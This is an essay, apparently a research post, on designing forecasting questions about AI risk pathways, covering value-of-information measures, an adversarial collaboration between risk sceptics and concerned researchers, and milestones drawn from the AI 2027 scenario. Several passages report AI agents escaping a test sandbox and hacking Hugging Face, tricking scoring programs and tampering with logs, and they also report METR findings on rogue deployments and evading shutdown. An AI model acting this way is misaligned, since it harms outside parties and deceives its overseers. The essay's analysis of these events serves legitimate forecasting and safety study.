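This is the main weakness of VOI as a guide to pathway questions, because it measures only what an answer reveals about the outcome. Suppose a forecaster thinks a state project and a private company are equally likely to build the first general AI, and that the risk of extinction is 10% either way. As before, a government takeover of a leading company has a probability of 0.8 on the state route and 0.2 on the company route. If the takeover happens, the state project becomes 80% likely, but the risk is

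P(U|c) = 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 10% = 10%

Without a takeover, the two weights swap and the answer is again 10%. As long as the takeover affects the risk only by showing who will build the AI, the question about it has zero value of information (VOI), and a researcher who ranked questions by VOI would discard it.

The repair is to measure information about the route itself. The formula keeps the same structure, but the probabilities of the routes replace the probability of U. If R stands for the route, and the sum runs over every route r,

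KL for an answer = Σ P(r|answer) × ln(P(r|answer)/P(r))

In the example, either answer raises the probability of one route from 50% to 80% and lowers the other's to 20%. The divergence is 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4 = 0.193 for either answer. The maximum for two equally likely routes is ln 2 = 0.693, so the takeover question scores 28% of the maximum for the route and zero for extinction.

The risks don't have to be exactly equal for VOI to mislead. Forecasters A and B both gave general AI a 40% chance by the end of 2040, with opposite views about who would build it. Here is what the takeover question is worth to each of them, using the probabilities from the original example and counting "no general AI by 2040" as a third possibility alongside the two routes:

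| Forecaster | VOI for whether general AI arrives | VOI for the route |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5% of maximum | 9.9% of maximum |
| B | 0.2% of maximum | 6.7% of maximum |

The question looks about as useless for predicting B as the popular platform questions did to the superforecasters. But for predicting the route, it provides a slightly larger share of the maximum value than the superforecasters' top question did for extinction.

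Measuring this way requires more from forecasters on each question, because they have to say how likely an indicator is on every route. With three routes, each indicator takes three numbers instead of two. But large trees need far fewer numbers if the indicators are independent once the route is fixed: ten indicators then take 32 numbers instead of 2,047. That independence is a strong assumption, since two indicators on the same route may well have a common cause. The question writer also needs a list of routes that do not overlap and leave nothing out, which is as difficult here as it was for questions about causes.

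One of the study's own questions, on an AI arms race, can resolve yes by two different routes. It resolves yes if the US and Chinese governments both spend heavily on AI while cooperating less, or if private investment is very high and no technology company dominates. The first condition is close to A's route and the second is close to B's, so a yes would not distinguish between them. Both groups rated the question as uninformative about extinction, and the writers could have split it in two with almost no extra effort.

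The other question is whether no aligned general AI exists by 2070. A yes could mean that every general AI is misaligned, or that nobody has built one. Experts thought a yes would multiply the risk by 1.5, and superforecasters thought it would multiply it by 0.8. McCaslin and colleagues suspect that the superforecasters were thinking of a world without general AI. If so, the two groups may have agreed on the risk in each world and disagreed only about which world a yes would indicate.

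### Two questions meet a real break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a technical report, OpenAI described the agents' actions as "unintended" and as a by-product of trying to solve the tests. An investigator called the incident "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. The deception and power-seeking questions should be able to classify events like this.

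The deception question can resolve yes in three ways. The first requires an unintended action by an AI from one of the top three labs. The action must lead to an inquiry by the company, a government or a regulator, and the inquiry must report that the AI deceived or may have deceived its developers. OpenAI did investigate, but some of the clearest evidence of deception comes from outsiders. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported on a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. Two of them work for METR, an independent evaluator of AI, and the third was on contract to it, so their findings don't come from the company or a regulator. According to Greenblatt's summary, the agents tried to trick the scoring program into accepting cheats and to tamper with logs. The criteria count concealment as deception, which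 favours a yes, but a strict reader could object that fooling a program is not fooling a developer.

The second way requires $10,000 of damage and a panel of experts who conclude that the AI hid its plan from people. Somebody would have to choose the panel. The third requires no harm, only a public report from a top lab that one of its best models was "deceptive", or something equivalent. OpenAI blamed "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks" in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. Because of the log tampering, most people would probably consider that equivalent to deception and resolve the question yes, but two careful judges could disagree.

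The power-seeking question covers the agents' behaviour better. Its list of qualifying actions includes hacking and getting around the developers' attempts to restrict the AI, and the agents did both. The AI must also have cost at least $5 million to develop, which is a low bar for a leading lab. But the question resolves yes only if the developers then try to "disable or destroy" the AI, and the criteria don't define "disable". It could mean stopping the test, cutting off the model's internet access, or retiring the model for good. Two identical break-ins could therefore resolve differently if one company retired its model and the other repaired its test environment and kept using the model.

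A yes would also cover two different pathways, because the criteria count both as power-seeking. An AI might hack because it seeks power in general, or because hacking is the easiest way to get a good score on a test. OpenAI's account fits the second. The pathways call for different remedies, since better scoring might stop an AI that hacks to score well but would do little about one that wants power for other reasons.

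A question writer could separate a power-seeking AI from one that is merely cheating by asking what the AI does once the task is over. One such question is "Will investigators find that an AI kept using stolen access after it had obtained its target score?" An AI pursuing only the score has little reason to do so. If the probability of a yes is 0.7 for a power-seeking AI and 0.1 for one that is merely cheating, a yes has a likelihood ratio of 7 in favor of power-seeking. Investigators could settle the question from access records without agreeing on what "power-seeking" means.

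## Questions chosen to divide two camps on AI risk

While the conditional-trees study was under way, the Forecasting Research Institute also brought together people who disagreed about AI risk and asked them to find questions that would settle the argument. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, March 2024) calls this an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to agree on what evidence would change their minds.

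### Eight weeks of argument

The project ran in April and May 2023 with 22 participants. The 11 sceptics came from the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where each had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1%. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, suggested many of them.

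The ultimate question was whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse that lasts at least a million years. The median sceptic initially put the probability at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%.

The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31, so the group probably spent around 1,200 hours on it. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp. The two summarised each other's views and then looked for indicators that would resolve by 2030. Participants and staff proposed about 250 ideas. The institute turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts, and participants then spent about an hour on each of the most promising. Their forecasts took the same form as in the conditional-trees study.

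By the end, the two camps' medians were 0.12% and 20%. Both could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they still disagreed. This result isn't unusual. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects, only about 34% reported that anyone's beliefs had shifted.

### How to measure a disagreement

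Value of information measures how much one person expects to learn from an answer. To find questions that would bring two people closer together, the institute used the value of discrimination (VOD), which is their current disagreement minus the disagreement to expect once they know the answer:

VOD = D(now) − [P(c) × D(if c) + P(not c) × D(if not c)]

Here c is the indicator and D is the disagreement between the two people's forecasts of the ultimate question. VOD is positive if the answer should narrow the disagreement and negative if it should widen it.

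The simplest choice for D is the gap in percentage points. In these invented examples, a worried forecaster starts at 25% and a doubtful one at 5%:

| Indicator | Forecaster | Chance of yes | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI treaty collapses | Worried | 50% | 29% | 21% |
| An AI treaty collapses | Doubtful | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| An AI escapes its developer's control | Worried | 50% | 40% | 10% |
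| An AI escapes its developer's control | Doubtful | 10% | 32% | 2% |

Both forecasters learn from news about the treaty, but they stay 20 points apart whatever happens, so the treaty question's VOD is zero. The gap narrows to 8 points however the escape question resolves, so that question's VOD is 12 points.

The gap between the forecasters can be expected to shrink only because they disagree about how likely an escape is. Each person's forecasts after a yes and after a no must average out to their current forecast. If both people give the indicator the same probability, the gaps after a yes and after a no must also average out to the current gap. The search for a question that will bring two people together should therefore start with near-term events they consider unequally likely.

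The institute's own measure of D is less simple. It combines what each person would gain, in log score, by switching to the other's forecast if the other were right. With p and q as the two forecasts, and KL as the divergence used for value of information, this is

D = KL(p ‖ q) + KL(q ‖ p)

This gives weight to the difference between 0.1% and 1%, which would count for little if measured in percentage points. For P(c), the institute uses the geometric mean of the two people's odds as a compromise between their probabilities.

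### The best question for 2030

The question that most reduced disagreement between the camps was whether METR (then named ARC Evals) or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation "in the wild". Counting its ten-minute and one-hour versions together, it ranked first for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, compared with only seven for the next best question.

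The table gives the camps' median forecasts and those of Blake and Yael, the pair with the median result (both names are aliases).

| Forecaster | Chance of yes | Catastrophe if yes | Catastrophe if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned, median | 25% | 25% | 22.8% |
| Sceptics, median | 1% | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Blake (sceptic) | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |

Blake and Yael started 22.7 points apart. A yes would widen the gap to 30.3 points and a no would narrow it to 19.2. Their combined probability of a yes is 22%, so the expected gap is

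0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6

or about one point less than before. On the institute's measure, the question should remove 5.35% of their disagreement. Nearly all of the movement would come from Yael becoming less worried after a no.

Even this small figure depends on whose probability of a yes we use. Yael, who puts it at 31.5%, expects the gap to stay at 22.7 points on average. Blake, who puts it at 15%, expects Yael to move 1.8 points closer on average. The 5.35% is a compromise between their views.

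The question should remove 23% of the disagreement between Flint, a sceptic, and Riley, a concerned participant, but it would make no difference to the disagreement between many other pairs and would increase it for a few. Some concerned participants thought a yes would mean that dangerous AI was coming sooner. Others would be reassured that evaluators were good enough to catch the problem, which helps explain why the concerned median is no higher after a yes than before.

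### Alignment research or demonstrated harm

The two camps found different questions informative. These are the median values of information for some of the questions, as a share of the maximum:

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 2.43% | 0.00% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 2.04% | 0.00% |
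| Experts agree that a theoretical solution to alignment should work | 1.51% | 0.01% |
| Evaluators find the three dangerous abilities (one-hour version) | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Superforecasters expect a technology that could kill everyone | 0.00% | 0.45% |

The concerned participants already believed that a very capable AI could kill everyone, so they wanted to know whether anyone would learn to align it first. Both camps gave a theoretical solution to alignment a 5% chance of arriving. It would lower the concerned participants' median forecast from 25% to 2% but leave the sceptics' median at 0.10%. The sceptics thought killing every human would be extremely hard and gave little weight to long theoretical arguments about what an AI would want. They would learn more from evidence of lethal technology, or of an AI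 seizing power or swinging an election.

A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that this difference need not reflect a general taste for theory. Someone who expects the future to break with the past has to explain why, while a sceptic can point to the historical record. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, so having to rely on one is still a weakness.

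Each camp's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants took such a change as a sign of new evidence. But these questions can increase the camps' disagreement. Riley's risk estimate would fall from 30% to 15% if the alignment researchers became less worried and rise to 33.8% if they did not. Claire, a sceptic, would stay at 0.0000001% either way. Since both thought the researchers would probably not become less worried, the question should increase their disagreement by about 10%. It also doesn't distinguish between pathways, because the researchers could become less worried thanks to a technical breakthrough, a treaty or slow progress.

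Several popular topics had no value for the median person in either camp. They included whether US economic growth will average at least 4% from 2023 to 2030 and whether the US government will require testing of AI systems before deployment.

### What the short-term questions could not reach

The best short-term question resolves about 5% of the disagreement between Blake and Yael. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that any single question for 2030 could explain roughly 5% to 10% of the disagreement between the camps. Several answers together might explain more, but the institute didn't ask for forecasts that combined them. Probability theory also limits how far sceptics can expect to move. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of later raising that estimate to 1% or higher.

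Much of the remaining disagreement was about timing. Both camps thought there was about a 90% chance that powerful AI would arrive by 2100, meaning AI better than humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields of thought. The institute also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the population, or a severe drop in human wellbeing.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
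|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to more than 30% because they are separate medians. The camps nearly agree on the danger over a thousand years, but the concerned participants expect almost all of it this century. Their median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

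The sceptics expected the delay because they pictured a different route, in which some important tasks would still need humans and robots would lag behind software. They also gave a 20% chance that people will develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, while the concerned gave 4%. A question about the cost of capable robots, or about companies holding back working systems, might test these expectations even if it barely changed anyone's forecast of catastrophe.

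### The evaluators' findings so far

The most direct evidence on the 2030 question comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. But according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could not have kept it running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

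That is not enough to resolve the question yes. The criteria require all three abilities, including avoiding deactivation in the wild, and METR found that agents could not reliably avoid it even inside a company. Models from 2025 were weaker, so tests of them would not have produced a yes either. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face showed that agents could get out of a test environment, but it doesn't prove that they could survive a determined attempt to stop them.

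A later finding could be harder to judge if, for example, an AI rented computers from several cloud companies and restarted itself whenever one closed its account. Some judges would count that as avoiding deactivation, while others would require the AI to survive a government's attempt to shut it down. The answer also depends on what evaluators can publish. METR let companies withdraw silently from its pilot and redact information, and it left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions.

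METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, which makes the sceptics' 1% estimate look too low. But a yes would not move Blake and Yael closer to agreement. On their 2023 forecasts, the question should widen their disagreement rather than narrow it once the chance of a yes rises above about 31%.

### Whether people update as they predicted

No participant appears to have published a new forecast in response to METR's findings, and most of the questions will not resolve until 2030. McCaslin and colleagues say that one next step for their own study is to check whether forecasters update as they expected to.

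The early evidence from the collaboration isn't encouraging. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would hardly change their forecasts. For one package of US policies, their median forecast of the risk was 20% if the government adopted it and 22.9% if it didn't. Yet six of the 11 lowered their forecasts during the project, and three of them cited the response of policymakers or the public as a reason. One participant's forecast fell from 60% to 30%, partly because public attention to AI risk had grown.

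Conditional forecasts also changed when people thought about them longer. One question concerned two AI disasters before 2030, the second deadlier than the first. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said this would raise the risk to 37%. After about an hour, the median was 17%, below where the group had started. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

Past accuracy doesn't show which camp to trust either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that resolved by mid-2025, and that both groups underestimated AI progress. For example, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but it happened in 2025.

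### Two camps are not two routes

People in the same camp can expect quite different futures. The participants also forecast whether world output will grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The median forecast was 43% among the concerned and 2% among the sceptics, with no overlap between the camps. But six concerned participants thought such growth would lower the risk of catastrophe, and five thought it would raise it. Some reasoned that AI able to produce that much growth must be controllable, and others that it must be powerful enough to be dangerous. This split within the concerned camp is closer to a disagreement about pathways than the split between the camps is.

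VOD can miss such disagreements entirely. Forecasters A and B gave the same 40% chance of general AI, so D(now) is zero and no answer can bring them closer on that endpoint. The question about a government takeover would leave them about 14 or 15 points apart whichever way it resolved, so its VOD is strongly negative. Someone looking for questions to settle disagreements would reject it, even though it reveals which route each expects.

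Applying the measure to the routes solves this problem, as it does for value of information. If D compares the probabilities that A and B give to a state project, a private company and no general AI by 2040, A and B disagree widely at first, and the takeover question should remove about 13% of their disagreement. The institute could not have calculated this from its participants' answers, because it asked how each indicator would change their estimates of the risk of catastrophe but not their expectations of how catastrophe would happen.

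## Scenarios cut into dated milestones

A written scenario describes how events might lead from the present to the outcome, which the collaboration's questions did not. Question writers can give each event in the scenario a deadline and track whether events unfold as described. Two projects did this on Metaculus in 2025, using very different scenarios.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that concentrates on AI able to speed up AI research. In 2027 its agents take over that research and superintelligence follows within the year, while the United States and China race each other. The story has two endings, "race" and "slowdown", and its stated goal is predictive accuracy. In June 2025, *Forecast AI 2027* (ChristianWilliams, 2025) announced a series of questions on three of the scenario's themes: AI capabilities, the race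 with China, and growing government oversight. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues gave input on the questions, and Metaculus lists 16 of them.

The other scenarios come from the Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways*, a separate project from the 2023 workshop with a similar name. In "Tool AI", developers build very capable systems but limit their agency, hoping to get most of the benefits of general AI without building it. In "d/acc" (decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration), many groups develop technology from the bottom up and put defences first. Both scenarios run to 2035, and Foresight Institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* offers them as starting points for critique, not predictions. A missed milestone therefore counts against AI 2027 as a forecast, but in the Foresight scenarios it shows only that the world is not heading toward a future that some people would like.

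### The questions and their forecasts

The AI 2027 series on Metaculus includes *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic have revenue of at least $100B* (2025). Two Metaculus questions on government oversight opened the same day: *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) and *Will the US government mandate security clearance from the employees* (2025). Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Meta, or Alphabet CEO pledge AI autonomy limits before 2027?* fits the Tool AI story. The table gives forecasts, taken at various dates, for these and some other Metaculus questions on the same themes.

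| Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic has revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027 | 54% |
| One of the three first reaches a valuation of $1 trillion | 47% in 2026, 32% in 2027 |
| The US requires security clearances for their research leads before 2028 | 40% |
| The US government takes control of an AI company or project before 2029 | 20%, later 23% |
| The US and China agree to limit frontier AI before 2029 | 9% |
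| US lead over China in AI at the start of 2027 | about 2 months |
| The chief executive of OpenAI, Meta or Alphabet commits to limits on AI autonomy before 2027 | 10% |

The question about government control resembles the invented indicator on which forecasters A and B differed, so answering it partly means forecasting who will build general AI.

### Turning a sentence into resolution criteria

AI 2027 says that AI systems "can do everything taught by a CS degree". Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* (2025) included this claim as an option to bet on. When a trader asked why the claim wasn't already true, the market's creator answered that the option would resolve yes if there was an established consensus that AI can fully replace a junior software engineer.

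That rule changes the claim in two ways. An AI could master everything in the degree and still be unable to maintain a company's code for a month. Employers could also be replacing junior engineers while experts still disagreed about it, and the option would then resolve no for lack of consensus. Traders gave the option a 48% chance, but they were forecasting the creator's rule more than the original sentence.

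Even a number can change its meaning. The same market asked whether the leading American company would have revenue of $45 billion in 2026. After a trader asked, the creator settled on total revenue from January to December, not the annualised figure at the end of the year, which scales up the latest month or so to a full year. In the scenario, annualised revenue reaches $55 billion in 2026. Suppose a company's annualised revenue starts the year at $20 billion, which is about where OpenAI finished 2025, and grows at a steady rate to $55 billion by December. Its total for the year would be

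(55 − 20) / ln(55/20) ≈ $35 billion

and the option would resolve no, even though the company had ended the year where the scenario put it.

The creator also left out questions that nobody could resolve accurately, and gave the example of whether OpenAI has a secret AI helping with its research. This was reasonable, but AI doing AI research inside a company drives the whole story, so the market could test the story's revenue predictions but not that mechanism.

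The Manifold market *As predicted by AI 2027, will AI surpass all living humans in coding ability by January 2027?* comes closer to testing the scenario's mechanism. Its creator decided that an AI agent must be able to replace any human developer in all their technical work, except work specific to AI research. One trader agreed with this standard but said the written criteria implied a different one. A commenter predicted that the market would resolve yes but that no explosion in AI progress would follow. In the scenario, superhuman coding matters because it speeds up AI research, so a question writer would need a second question about how large that speedup is.

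### Five likely milestones can make an unlikely story

Suppose a story has five milestones, each with a 70% chance. If they are independent, meaning that none makes another more or less likely, the chance of the whole story is

0.7⁵ ≈ 17%

But one event in a story usually leads to the next. If the first milestone has a 70% chance and each later one has a 90% chance once all the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole story is

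0.7 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 46%

A platform that asks about each milestone separately can't tell these cases apart, because the forecasts may be identical. In the linked case, the second milestone's overall chance depends on how likely it is if the first one fails. If that is 23%, then

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.23 ≈ 0.70

which is the same 70% as in the independent case. The later milestones can also come to 70% each, as long as they keep some chance of happening after the story has broken down.

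If five milestones are each forecast at 70%, the probability that all five happen can be anywhere from 0% to 70%. It is 70% if the milestones always happen together or not at all. It can be 0% because the five 30% chances of failure add up to 150%, which is enough for at least one milestone to fail in every possible future.

The same problem affects the real forecasts. Metaculus forecasters gave security clearances a 40% chance and government control a 20% chance. One forecaster might think that the government would take control only as the next step after clearances. For this person the chance of both is 20%, and clearances would raise the chance of government control to 50%. Another might think the two are unrelated, so that the chance of both is 8% and clearances would leave the chance of control at 20%. Only the first forecaster expects oversight to tighten step by step, as a route would,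 but both enter the same two numbers. (The deadlines are a year apart, which this example ignores.)

A question writer could instead ask for each milestone's probability assuming that all the earlier ones have happened. This still takes five numbers, and multiplying them gives the probability of the whole story. However, Metaculus would annul the later questions if an earlier milestone failed, so the fifth question would count 51% of the time in the linked case and 24% in the independent one. A simpler solution is to keep the separate questions and add one about whether all five milestones will happen. If they all do, the result favours the linked view over the independent one by 46 to 17, a likelihood ratio of about 2.7.

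A long scenario is improbable even when each part of it is likely. If the 16 questions in the AI 2027 series described independent events with a 90% chance each, the chance of all 16 happening would be 19%. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that their scenario is one of many possible futures. Its date is also one of many possibilities. The AI Futures Project, the research group Kokotajlo founded, published its *Timelines Forecast* (2025) with the scenario. In that forecast, 2027 was among the most likely single years for a superhuman coder, but the forecasters' medians were 2028, 2030 and 2033. Scenario writers have to choose one year, and they can reasonably choose the most likely one even if the event will probably happen later.

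### Which milestones separate the stories

To sort the milestones, we need to know how likely each one is in each scenario. The published forecasts don't include these probabilities, so we invented the ones below for illustration. The last column shows how much information each milestone gives about the route, using the measure from the discussion of conditional trees. It assumes that we initially consider AI 2027 and Tool AI equally likely.

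| Milestone | Chance in AI 2027 | Chance in Tool AI | Likelihood ratio of a yes | Information about the route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion in revenue | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1% of maximum |
| Security clearances | 0.7 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 19% |
| Government control | 0.4 | 0.05 | 8 | 14% |
| Pledge to limit autonomy | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.17 | 9% |

High revenue barely helps distinguish these two scenarios, because companies can earn a lot from obedient tools as well as from autonomous agents. The same is true of faster chips, better benchmark scores and higher valuations. Revenue would be more useful for recognising d/acc, since a decentralised industry is less likely to contain a company with such high revenue.

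The question about government control has the highest ratio, but the question about clearances is more informative. Government control is unlikely even in AI 2027, so an observer learns little if it doesn't happen. Its absence would favour Tool AI by a ratio of only 1.6, compared with 2.7 for the absence of clearances.

The pledge could separate the stories well, but only with careful criteria. The question requires "specific limitations" on autonomy. A chief executive's promise that the company's AI will always ask before spending a customer's money would qualify, and it sounds like Tool AI. But AI 2027 also has assistants that ask users to confirm purchases, in its account of mid-2025, and they don't prevent what comes later. A version about limits on AI agents doing the company's own research would be closer to the point where the stories diverge.

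AI 2027's early milestones don't help predict which of its two endings will happen. AI 2027 includes the slowdown as a second branch from roughly the same premises, so everything before the branch is equally likely on the way to either ending (a likelihood ratio of 1). Someone who mainly wants to know whether things will end well has to wait for the branch or find an earlier sign that isn't in the scenario.

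### Grades for 2025 and 2026

In early 2026, the scenario's authors compared their first year with what had happened. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on the quantitative measures ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on pace. These are some of the individual results:

| AI 2027's prediction | What happened |
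|---|---|
| 85% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of $18 billion for the leading company | About $20 billion |
| A valuation of $500 billion in June 2025 | Reached by October 2025 |
| Agents that impress but are unreliable | Broadly right, though coding agents may have been more reliable |
| A leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | A lead of 0 to 2 months |
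| An AI that is great at helping with AI research | A lot of help with coding, less with the rest |

The 65% is an average across categories of prediction, used because 7 of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power. A plain average of all 15 would give 75%, and their median is 84%. The length of coding task that AI can complete grew at 1.04 times the pace of the central projection, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the graph originally published, which contained an error.

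The authors then adjusted the scenario's dates to the 65% pace. In the scenario, the takeoff fills 2027, from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would start after 32 months and end after 51, running from late 2027 to mid-2029. They also expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, so they moved the takeoff back further, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

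This calculation assumes that the world is following the scenario's route, only at a different speed. The authors estimate the pace only if events are roughly on track and not "veering off in a different direction entirely", but they give no rule for deciding this, and a reader could judge differently. A close race between several companies is a different situation from one company having a lead of up to nine months, because a company that is barely ahead has less room to slow down. One reader commented that it no longer made sense to say any company was in the lead, because different companies were ahead in different areas.

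Many of the correct predictions also give little evidence about the route. The authors call one passage an easy prediction because it was already true when they published it. Ordinary forecasters made similar mistakes about the rest. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey meant to track something like an "AI 2027 worldview". Respondents expected a score of 88% on the coding benchmark by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%. They also expected the AI companies' combined revenue to be about half of what it was. Someone could therefore have been too optimistic about the benchmark without having read the scenario.

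The China part is harder to grade. According to *AI 2027*, China wakes up to general AI by mid-2026. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, which looked at the evidence before that date, found no clear signal either way. Manifold's *CCP AGI‑Pilled by 2027?* tries to define such a signal by requiring at least three of five criteria. One is an official Chinese document that sets a goal for general AI specifically, with a rough timeline. That market stood at 40%. A government racing in secret would avoid publishing such a document, so the market could resolve no even if China were racing to build general AI.

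Grades for 2026 are still incomplete, but some of the gaps have closed. A reply on the blog Second Thoughts about the authors' scoring said that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario since the grading and that valuation was roughly on track. It also said that one of the worst scores, for how much AI speeds up software research, mostly reflected a lower estimate of the speedup at the start of 2025, not a lower estimate of how fast it was growing.

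### The November 2026 update

That speedup matters more to the route than revenue does, because the scenario gets from useful agents to superintelligence by having AI accelerate AI research. It is also hard to measure. METR's randomised trial found that early-2025 tools slowed experienced programmers down, while Anthropic's technical staff reported a median twofold coding speedup.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors have moved their dates back and forth. A trader on Manifold summarised their view in late 2025 as the same scenario, a few years later, with Kokotajlo expecting events to start unfolding in 2029 and co-author Eli Lifland in 2030. By April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder at mid-2028, down from late 2029. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than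 stop using it for software engineering. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again.

METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from this that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, a speedup that came five months earlier than in the original scenario. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

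They reached this conclusion in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgment in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating the speedup reported by staff gives mid-2028. They also looked at just the runs of their AI progress simulation in which AI had produced a 1.7-fold acceleration by November 2026. The median date in those runs was February 2027, but it was later when they also required a smaller acceleration in May.

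The last method deserves some caution. Even the most aggressive version of the simulation had given an acceleration that large less than a 4% chance, so the February date comes from a small set of unusual runs. A rival model that had given it a 20% chance would now be favored over this one by a likelihood ratio of at least five. The acceleration supports the scenario's story but is evidence against the model used to date it, and the authors have begun looking for what went wrong.

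The milestone would also be hard to resolve. A superhuman AI researcher exists when a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers working without AI. No company is likely to face that choice, so a question writer would need to substitute something observable, such as the share of departing research staff that a company doesn't replace.

### Being right about the route and wrong about the date

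Between 2025 and late 2026, the scenario's dates moved later by years and then back again, but its description of the route hardly changed. A question with a deadline combines route and timing in a single probability. Two forecasters may both give clearances a 40% chance of coming before 2028 for different reasons. One is 80% sure that they will come eventually and thinks that, if they do, there is a 50% chance they will come in time. The other thinks they will come before 2028 or never. If 2028 arrives without clearances, Metaculus would give both forecasters the same score, but the first should still give clearances a 67% chance of coming eventually, while the second should stop expecting them.

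The opposite mistake, crediting a scenario for its dates when its pathway was wrong, would be easier to miss. Suppose AI takes over AI research in 2027, as the scenario predicted, but at four companies at once, with no government control and little interest from China. The capability milestones would resolve yes, but a government that had prepared to supervise one leading company would have made the wrong plans.

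A question writer can test the order of events in a scenario separately from their dates by replacing the deadline with another event, as Christiano did with the two doublings of output. One example is "Will the US require security clearances before an AI company stops hiring human researchers?", though nobody knows when that question will resolve.

### Paying for comments

Neither project paid anyone for accuracy. AI 2027 is a question series, which, according to Metaculus' *FAQ*, has no prize pool and awards no medals, unlike a tournament. The Foresight Institute offered $5,000 to the eight people who wrote the best comments on its questions. The competition ended in November 2025, but the questions stay open until 2030, so people would have had to wait years for an accuracy prize.

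Paying forecasters for comments is worthwhile if the aim is to learn which pathways they expect. Under the question about a pledge to limit autonomy, Metaculus gives one reason to forecast higher, which is that a highly visible incident might prompt commitments. Its reasons to forecast lower are that companies currently have little incentive and that the trend is toward more autonomy. Two people might both answer 10%, one because they think an incident is unlikely and the other because they expect an incident but think companies would ignore it. Only their comments would show that they expect quite different futures.

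But judges of a comment prize can reward only what seems insightful at the time, and a well-written comment may turn out to be wrong. If the rules had also required each commenter to name one event that would change their forecast, and by how much, some comments would have contained conditional forecasts that someone could check later.

### Questions that only a story would suggest

Writing a scenario can suggest specific questions that few people would think of if they started from a topic like "AI and government". For example, someone writing a story about a race with China has to work out what the government would do first. Restricting who can know the secrets is a natural step, which leads to a question about security clearances for the research leads at three named companies. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and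 started again, which forced them to explain how each stage led to the next. They chose to be concrete because claims about the future are often "frustratingly vague".

A well-known scenario also attracts forecasters. The question about government control had 82 at an early count, while Metaculus' similar question about nationalising AI companies had three in June 2026. The scenario's fame probably explains part of the difference.

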